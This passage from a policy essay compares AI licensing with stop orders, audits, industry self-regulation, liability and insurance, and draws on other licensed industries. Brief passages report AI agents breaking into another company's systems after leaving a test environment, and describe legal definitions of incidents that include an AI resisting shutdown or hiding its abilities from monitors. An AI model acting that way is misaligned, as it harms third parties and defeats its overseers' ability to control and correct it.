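A more serious problem with thresholds is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed only dominant platforms, and note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. They also expect small models to keep catching up with larger ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold might eventually make sense. But that would bring small developers back under the rules, along with the $10 million programme. Once a small company can afford to train a dangerous model, a government has to either exempt it or make it comply with the licensing rules.

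Supporters of licensing can also reply that training costs already keep almost everyone out. When a training run costs $1.4 billion, a licence adds little to the barrier. Sacks himself called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly in a September 2026 post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), and they had reached that position without any licensing law.

The barrier grows as training gets cheaper, though. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If frontier models got cheaper at the same rate, a model that costs $1.4 billion to train today would cost about $32 million in seven years, and the $10 million programme would add almost a third. A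 licence that hardly affects competition when it is introduced could therefore become one of the main barriers later. The government could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but a model that can design pathogens would still be dangerous once it was cheap to train.

### Who shapes the conditions

Tom Wheeler, who called licences acts of exclusion in a piece for Brookings, ran perhaps the largest federal licensing programme as chairman of the FCC. Broadcasting licences were supposed to prevent interference between stations and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years, Wheeler writes, the industry got the government to weaken or drop many of these expectations, while broadcasters kept their exclusive frequencies. Their licences had made them rich, and they used the resulting political power to protect their interests.

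If Wheeler is right, a high licence value has a drawback that the q × V model leaves out. A company with a $100 billion licence has a strong reason to obey the conditions, but an equally strong reason to lobby for weaker conditions or a more forgiving regulator. Lobbying is legal and may well be cheaper than compliance.

The FCC has to exclude some radio stations because two can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place. Wheeler recognises that nothing comparable limits the number of AI models. A government could license every developer that meets its standards. If an AI licence did become what Wheeler calls a "golden ticket", it would be because of how the government designed it.

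The economist Bruce Yandle explains such outcomes with his theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the ban because it removes their legal competition for a day. Regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of supporter. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle suggests that Altman played both parts before the Senate in 2023. He made the moral case by warning about the technology, while a licensing agency could have let OpenAI help write the standards for everyone else. Yandle is also wary of regulatory sandboxes, in which officials supervise companies' product tests, because companies could use them to learn what their rivals are developing.

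This theory doesn't require anyone to be lying. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Even Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, a libertarian attack on Anthropic's "horribly-authoritarian policies", accepts that Amodei truly fears for civilisation, but notes that the policies stand to make the company a lot of money. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists invest in start-ups. But the theory fits almost any regulation, including rules that work well. Airline safety rules, for example, benefit airlines by keeping out careless rivals, and they also benefit passengers. The better test is what a company asks for when it drafts the rules.

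For example, in October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that serious harm was foreseeable and imminent. Serious harm would mean losses above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and would count only if it came from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

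In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and said it could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Sacks attacked the same draft for burdening start-ups. Both could be right, because a law can require tests and reports that small companies struggle to afford while making it very difficult to halt a large company's model. An incumbent acting purely in its own interest would want that combination.

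Anthropic disputes this account of its motives. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the company would revise parts of the text (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Lobbying doesn't prove capture, but Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher probability that a state will license health occupations.

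Capture could also happen through the evaluators. Sacks said that METR, the independent organisation that investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy helped fund METR, and that one of Open Philanthropy's founders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic's framework suggests declarations of interest, waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs in the industry, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator, but it wouldn't do much about personal ties in a field so small that most of the experts know each other.

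So far the government has treated Anthropic too harshly to fit a simple story of capture. The company lost a Pentagon contract in March 2026, and in June a government order made it switch off two models. Mises Wire concludes that companies that help build up the state's power can't count on controlling it, which is a danger of licensing separate from capture.

People who fear regulatory capture can still support regulation. Sacks told Amodei and Altman in September 2026 to "go ahead" and slow down, since they needed nobody's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, whose company he considers to be winning the AI race. But he thinks the worst arrangement is a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investment, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, writing that nobody should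 trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei also says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, though Sacks had accused him of seeking that protection.

### Fewer suppliers and shared faults

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about concentration does not depend on the cost of compliance. When thousands of applications run on one model, as they already did on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can use it against all of them.

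Mistakes also stop being independent when many organisations use the same model. Suppose five employers screen job applications with different tools, and each tool wrongly rejects a particular kind of good candidate 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five will reject the same person about 0.03% of the time. If they all use one model that makes the same decision each time, the figure is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor have similar concerns about speech and opinion, because a few developers would decide what people may discuss with a chatbot and could influence what very large numbers of users think.

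Howard worries more about the people inside the companies. A developer's staff can use the full model, while customers get a restricted service. This advantage grows as AI becomes more powerful, especially since developers use their best models to build the next ones. People who want that power will try to steal the weights, or to get jobs at the companies or in the government departments that supervise them. Howard thinks the licensing board itself could become the most powerful group in the world.

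Much of this concentration has happened without licences. GPT-3.5 became widespread in an open market, and Anthropic itself chose which firms could use Claude Mythos Preview. Licensing would make concentration worse if it removed suppliers that would otherwise have survived, and licence holders have a commercial interest in it removing open-weight models in particular. More suppliers would not necessarily make different mistakes, because developers train on much of the same text and one that distils a competitor's model may copy its faults. But a single supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and non-profit organisations build and test leading models, which would bring in people with different interests as well as more models.

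### Discipline without exclusion

The hardest criticism for supporters of licensing to answer is that customers may be paying for the deterrent. In the earlier example, a company feared losing a licence that brought in $10 billion of extra profit a year. If the company earns that profit because the government keeps competitors out, customers pay the $10 billion every year through higher prices, to deter breaches worth up to $20 billion. If the government instead licensed every qualified applicant and competition drove prices down to cost, the extra profit would disappear, and the threat of losing the licence would no longer deter breaches.

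Developers can also profit without restrictions on entry. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $2 trillion when no law required it to have a licence, because they expected it to profit from better models, loyal customers and access to computing. If a government required a licence and granted one to every developer that met published standards, it would put those profits at risk without creating new ones. Customers would pay no more than they do now, apart from the cost of compliance.

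The threat of revocation depends on the leading companies staying profitable. If the cost of matching them falls as fast as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, competition will reduce their profits and weaken the threat. The regulator might then be tempted to refuse new applicants, because a few rich licence holders are easier to discipline than many poor ones. A law could guard against this by requiring the regulator to license anyone who meets the standards and by letting rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic's framework includes similar safeguards for its own proposals. An agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

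Open licensing would still do little to deter a start-up that has no profits to lose. A forfeitable bond, which Becker and Stigler's work suggests, could help. If a start-up could gain $20 million from a breach, and the regulator detected half of all breaches and always took the bond when it did, the bond would have to exceed $40 million to deter the breach. If the start-up could otherwise earn 10% on that money, and the bond paid no interest, posting it would cost about $4 million a year. That is also a barrier to entry, though a lower one than the $10 million compliance programme, and an honest start-up would eventually get its $40 million back.

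## The case for other tools: stop orders, audits, liability and insurance

Many people who want the law to restrain AI companies would still let them release a model without prior approval. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for licences. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Two weeks later, leading developers signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House accord.

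Stop orders, audits, industry bodies, liability and insurance can all restrain a company without making every release wait for official approval. Most also leave the market open to newcomers, although audits and insurance cost money.

### What companies do without a law

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence on voluntary restraint. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a looser one. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

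Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, but the company's own policy doesn't go that far. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It also keeps a promise to delay development if Anthropic is leading the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic was choosing how much of its competitive position to give up, and it sometimes gives up a good deal, as when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public that same spring despite the same competition. But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic broke no law by changing its promise, and it risked little more than its reputation.

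Business customers might supply some of the missing pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can also add safety training before they compete for customers. Errors cost the businesses money, and training makes errors rarer, with diminishing returns.

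Competition generally pushes these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The developer that supplies them may spend too little, because they keep part of the benefit. For example, if extra training would cost the developer $50 million and save the businesses $100 million, but the developer could recover only $40 million in higher fees, it wouldn't do the training.

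Tsoy's model covers lesser errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes. Although the people harmed by these errors are paying customers, a developer can still underinvest in safety. Minimum safety standards raised this investment in the model, but strict ones reduced profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

### Stopping a model already in use

Members of the US House introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would let the government halt a model it had never approved. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as still in committee that September. Both will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass them, but they show how differently stop orders can work.

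Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that took effect as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both in an emergency. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could review the order during that time only on constitutional grounds. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. A federal court in Washington could then overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

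The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That would rule out improvised orders like the one Anthropic received in June, if officials based them on that kind of risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, although the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Incidents would include a system resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities from monitors, as well as unintended conduct that killed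 at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of damage.

The bill doesn't count events that occur during "structured testing". It might therefore not have covered the best-known incident of the year, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. But the bill describes red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so lawyers could also argue that the break-in counts.

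Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide whether to stop a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, so going to court needn't be slow. But the government would have to win its case before the model stopped, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the model would stop first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, like Hashim, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he still called it "pretty reasonable", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

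The European Union already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 92 and 93 of its AI Act have let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may hold talks with the developer before making such a request. It can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

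| Power | Who may act | Evidence needed | Speed | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough at first | Takes effect on delivery | Constitutional claims only for up to 45 days, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred outside testing | At the Secretary's order; an internal appeal doesn't pause it | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
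| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a large enough disaster from listed causes | When the judge rules | A judge decides before the model stops |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | For a recall, that it is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | EU courts, after the Commission has decided |

A temporary order deters much less than the loss of a valuable licence. If a company has $10 billion a year of profit at stake, as in the earlier licence example, a 45-day order would cost it about $1.2 billion, and a 90-day order immediately afterwards would raise the total to $3.7 billion. At the same 20% chance that the government detects a breach and acts, the threat of both orders would deter only breaches worth up to about $740 million, compared with $20 billion for the licence. Officials might well be more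 willing to suspend a model than to close a company, but even if they acted on every breach they detected, the orders would deter only breaches worth up to about $1.85 billion.

A stop order mostly rewards companies for being able to fix problems quickly, because the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift the order once the risk is gone. It also gives them a reason to keep quiet about a danger, since reporting it could get the model suspended.

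The fines for ignoring an order look surprisingly low. They could be $10 million a day for each violation under the FRONTIER Act, or $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company earning $10 billion a year makes about $27 million a day, so a company that profitable might prefer to pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an order also faces up to 10 years in prison, which executives would probably take more seriously.

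### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under Anthropic's threshold, a judge could act before anyone had died. The threshold describes an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the government would have to persuade the judge that the risk of such an event was real and close. Baker Botts notes that, judging by the incidents leading labs have disclosed, AI has not yet caused deaths or damage on that scale.

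The threshold wording in Anthropic's draft bill mirrors California's SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the disasters a developer must plan for, so a high threshold limits only how much the developer has to plan and report. In Anthropic's draft, the thresholds limit when the government can step in.

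The FRONTIER Act uses the same two numbers as the Anthropic threshold that Mother Jones called alarming. It counts only harm from a single incident, so if criminals used a model to carry out 200 separate attacks on hospitals, each costing $20 million, no attack would come near the threshold even though the total would be $4 billion. The bill gives the government more latitude on timing than Anthropic's draft does. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a model that could help someone build a weapon might qualify today even if nobody was close to building one. Under Anthropic's draft, the same model could stay on sale if a judge took "imminent" to mean that the disaster itself was close.

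Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 framework listed four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The October draft's power to halt a model leaves out the fourth. If a developer's models were improving their successors too fast for anyone to check them, a court could not order a halt under the draft until one of the other dangers became imminent. Amodei has since proposed a waiting period for that situation.

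### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure laws make misconduct easier to detect and help customers, investors and courts react to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Decoder described these requirements in *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, when SB 53 was still a bill. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Because developers must follow the policies they publish, they have a reason to keep them vague.

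The FRONTIER Act would deal with this by letting the Commerce Department set minimum contents for such policies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit for large developers and closer supervision for very large ones, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The very large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

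These auditors would need a licence, though the developers wouldn't. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, so it would be strict mainly for fear of losing its licence. The developer chooses which auditor to hire, and this would be the auditor's main reason to be lenient.

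The auditors would also have to apply a standard that could allow risks few members of the public would accept. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. On a simple expected-value reading, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits could carry a 1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, because 1% of $5 trillion is $50 billion.

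In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies based on measures such as their annual spending on AI research, rather than regulating models based on the computing used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had longer to reason before replying. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

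Officials would also have to decide which computing counts as training. Developers restart failed runs and use models to generate training data, and they may soon sell models that keep learning while in use. Each state could count this computing differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

A rule for the whole company also covers risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to find out what the risks are, and officials can collect evidence from a company before anyone agrees on which properties make a model dangerous. A licensing agency has to decide much earlier what to refuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument counts mainly against licensing models one at a time. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, so a government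 could accept their whole argument and still require a company licence.

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) comes closer to approval regulation but stops short of it. Once the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

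In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. A developer would gain from an understaffed evaluator, although OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws like SB 53 immediately, but CAISI might need years to develop reliable tests, and until then neither set of rules would work.

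A warning from CAISI could still hurt a developer in court, because the developer's published reason for going ahead would be useful evidence for anyone suing it if the model later caused the harm that CAISI had predicted. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

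Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter approach in October 2026. Independent auditors would verify that covered models met federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a model that failed its audit could not be released, the auditor's approval would in effect be a licence.

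### Letting the industry police itself

Thomas would give much of this work to the industry, under government supervision. The example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbroking firms must join. It writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. An AI version could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most major developers already belong to.

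Such a body could hire experts at market salaries and update a test without waiting for Congress. It could also let competitors agree on precautions without breaking competition law. Compulsory membership, like a licence that every developer needs, would ease developers' fear of losing ground to a careless domestic rival, which was Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise.

FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually ends its business, so membership works much like a licence. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) explains why a private body can't easily hold that power. The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive powers to private organisations, and in 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. More government review makes the arrangement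 legally safer but slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body.

Frazier expects an AI version to drift towards government control, as securities regulation did when Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Frazier prefers several specialised bodies, perhaps one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. They would test models and set technical standards, but could not block a release without a federal agency. Frazier acknowledges that developers might then try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body.

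Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen members and thinks they would be easier to watch than thousands of stockbrokers. But they would also find it easier to protect one another. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board, and an AI body would need outsiders on its board from the start.

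### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Officials don't have to know in advance which precautions those are, and a careful company can release its product without waiting for approval.

In September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft combined this general legal duty with a stop order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state AI laws.

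The incentive that liability creates depends on which harms a company has to pay for. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic was backing an opposing bill. The bill OpenAI backed would exempt developers from paying for the largest accidents but not for small ones, which is the reverse of what a safety policy needs. By June, OpenAI's blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms.

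Insurance can make liability work better because an insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong. If a developer buys $50 billion of cover and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at 1%, the premium will be at least $500 million a year. Better safeguards that halved the risk would save the developer $250 million a year.

But an insured company also has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only under certain conditions:

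- The company would otherwise take too little care. It might be unable to pay for the harm, be racing a competitor, or have overconfident founders.
- The insurer can judge the risk and influence it, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for dangerous conduct or refusing cover.
- The market doesn't reward lax insurers. When insurers compete hard for customers, they may underprice risks or accept box-ticking.

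Trout finds many of the problems in the first condition among frontier AI companies, but doesn't expect the insurance market to solve them on its own. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to demand that they take care. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be insuring itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a law.

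Thomas is more sceptical. Private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, which is less than the cover on a single airliner and half the FRONTIER Act's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The government provides further insurance and also licenses the plants. Cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' losses, and did so mostly by requiring basic measures such as prompt software updates. Insurers could probably get rid of the worst practices in AI too, but they have little experience with which to judge the most advanced models.

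### When nobody can pay

The main argument for prior permission is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a developer worth $2 trillion can't lose more than $2 trillion, so the precaution is worth only $2 billion to its shareholders, who would rather save the money. Compulsory insurance of $50 billion would change this little, since the lower risk would cut the yearly premium by only about $50 million.

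This argument supports checking models before release more than it supports relying on fear of revocation. Losing a licence can't cost shareholders more than the company is worth either. A developer that had caused a $10 trillion catastrophe would be bankrupt with or without its licence. To deter a developer, revocation has to follow a breach that comes before any catastrophe, while the company still has something to lose.

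Opponents of licensing can reply that their tools also work before a catastrophe. Auditors can find a danger, and a stop order can then halt the model. Courts could also award large punitive damages after a near miss, making the company pay for reckless conduct while it is still solvent. Thomas doubts the law could define a near miss quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

A licence and a stop order lead to different results mainly when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. A licence keeps the model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough, which delays harmless models. A stop order lets people use the model until the government has shown that it is too dangerous, so some dangerous models reach users.

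Whether prior review or stop orders would cost less depends on how large the catastrophe is and how quickly the regulator works. Suppose one release in 100 would cause a catastrophe, prior review would catch 80% of the dangerous models, and stop orders would catch 50% of them in time. If review delayed each release by three months, at a cost of $2.5 billion in lost profit, 100 reviews would cost $250 billion and prevent an average of 0.3 more catastrophes than stop orders. Review would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe cost more than about $830 billion. If review took a week, that figure would fall to about $64 billion. Both figures would be higher if they included what customers lose by waiting. On these invented numbers, prior review would be well worth its cost if it prevented a pandemic that kills millions, but not if it prevented a disaster that barely passes the $1 billion threshold.

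## Do licensed sellers hold back? Evidence from alcohol, gambling, banking and nuclear power

If fear of losing a licence restrains companies, licensed sellers in other industries should sometimes give up profitable conduct that no law forbids. Distillers, bookmakers and nuclear operators have all done this, and economists have tested whether banks with valuable charters take fewer risks. But a company may hold back either because it fears for its own licence or because its whole industry fears a stricter law. Behaving well protects a company's own licence but does much less to prevent a law that a competitor provokes, so a company that fears only new laws is tempted to leave the restraint to its competitors.

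### Distillers and the airwaves

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) describes the radio ban as a concession to people angered by the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. Beer and wine makers, whom the public disliked less, made no such promise. Sixty years after the radio ban began, a spokeswoman for the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), gave a similar account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. She said that distillers had only just got their licences back, were politically weak, and offered the ban as an olive branch. The newspaper added that no documented history explains the ban.

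The distillers' restraint may not have come from fear for their own licences, because the clearest licence threat of the period was aimed at radio stations. In February 1934 the Federal Radio Commission announced that stations which ignored its concerns about spirits advertising would face a hearing when they applied to renew their licences, where they would have to show that staying on the air served the public interest. NAB (1934), the broadcasters' association, told its members that this expressed the Commission's attitude and was not a regulation. *Radio Advertising* (1934), in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported more bluntly that stations faced the loss of their licences. When the distillers gave up radio advertising two years later, many stations would already have been nervous about carrying it, so the distillers' sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

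DISCUS's review board hears complaints about advertisements and urges advertisers to change or withdraw any that break the industry's code, but DISCUS can't revoke anyone's licence. Its *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018) puts members' compliance with the board's decisions at 100% over the decades. That figure is the association's own and covers only advertisements that drew complaints.

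The broadcasting ban held for 60 years on radio and 48 on television, then collapsed within months. Spirits sales had fallen from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995 the distillers' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% to 29%, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memorandum on using television. They chose to move gradually onto cable and local stations without announcing that they were leaving the ban. Seagram's whisky commercial ran on cable in March 1996 and on a Texas station that June. A rival had already broken the ban by advertising a brandy for five years, apparently on Spanish-language television, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). On 7 November the DISCUS board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country,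 voted unanimously to drop the ban.

*Regulation* also gives weight to a Supreme Court decision of May 1996, which struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. After that, a law against all broadcast advertising of spirits would probably not have survived in court, so the distillers had less to fear from Congress. The ruling may well have encouraged other distillers to follow Seagram, but it can't have started the collapse of their voluntary ban, because Seagram had written its plan and run its first commercial before the judges decided. It's also unclear whether the voluntary ban had cost the distillers much. Analysts at the time blamed falling sales on healthier habits, drink-driving laws and a shift away from strong drink, and sales of vodka and rum were growing without television advertising.

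The television networks' response is better evidence for the power of licences. ABC, CBS and Fox refused the distillers' money, and the main networks were still refusing it in April 1998 (Los Angeles Times, 1998). NBC accepted a vodka advertisement in December 2001 but dropped its plan to run liquor commercials the following March (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*). The networks held back for more than five years after the distillers had stopped doing so. They and their affiliates depended on station licences from the FCC, which gave the agency influence over television even though it didn't regulate advertising (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996).

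But ESPN and MTV refused the advertisements too, and cable channels need no broadcasting licence. Both groups may have been protecting their income from beer advertising. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and broadcasters privately worried that a fight over spirits would end in restrictions on beer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Urges Advertisers to Protect Children From Liquor Ads* (1996). The FCC also posed little threat. In July 1997 its commissioners split two to two on whether to open an inquiry, and the two opponents doubted that the agency had jurisdiction. Many licensed radio stations accepted the distillers' advertisements.

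### Shops with nothing to gain from a sale

Some governments have tried to remove sellers' reason to sell more instead of punishing those who do. *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), a report by Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott for John D. Rockefeller Jr., recommended that American states sell spirits themselves, because a private seller would always try to increase consumption. Seventeen states still run some part of the trade. In Sweden, the state company Systembolaget has a monopoly on selling wine, spirits and strong beer to take home. The idea goes back to Gothenburg in 1865, where a company took over the town's spirits licences and capped its shareholders' return. Its pub managers earned nothing from selling spirits, though they could profit from food.

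Robert Hahn and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of places that had ended state monopolies on alcohol sales. Sales per person of the newly privatised drinks rose by a median of 44%, although the results varied widely. A voluntary advertising ban is unlikely to have had an effect that large. But staff incentives can't explain all of the increase, because privatisation also brings more shops and longer hours. When Washington State closed its monopoly in 2012, the number of places selling spirits went from about 330 to more than 1,400. Under a monopoly, the state treasury also still gains from every bottle sold, even if the shop staff don't.

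Regulators can copy part of this arrangement without nationalisation by using licences to limit what companies may pay their sales staff for. British bookmakers have accepted such a rule for the employees who look after their heaviest gamblers.

### Betting advertisements around live sport

In August 2019 British gambling companies stopped showing most television advertisements during live sports events held before 9 pm, and for five minutes before and after them. This "whistle-to-whistle" ban exempted horse and dog racing, as well as advertisements for lotteries and bingo. The companies all need a licence from the Gambling Commission, but the ban was part of a voluntary industry code, so breaking it would not in itself have broken a licence condition. By contrast, the general advertising rules, which deal mostly with content, are a licence condition, according to a minister's statement recorded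 by Parallel Parliament (2024).

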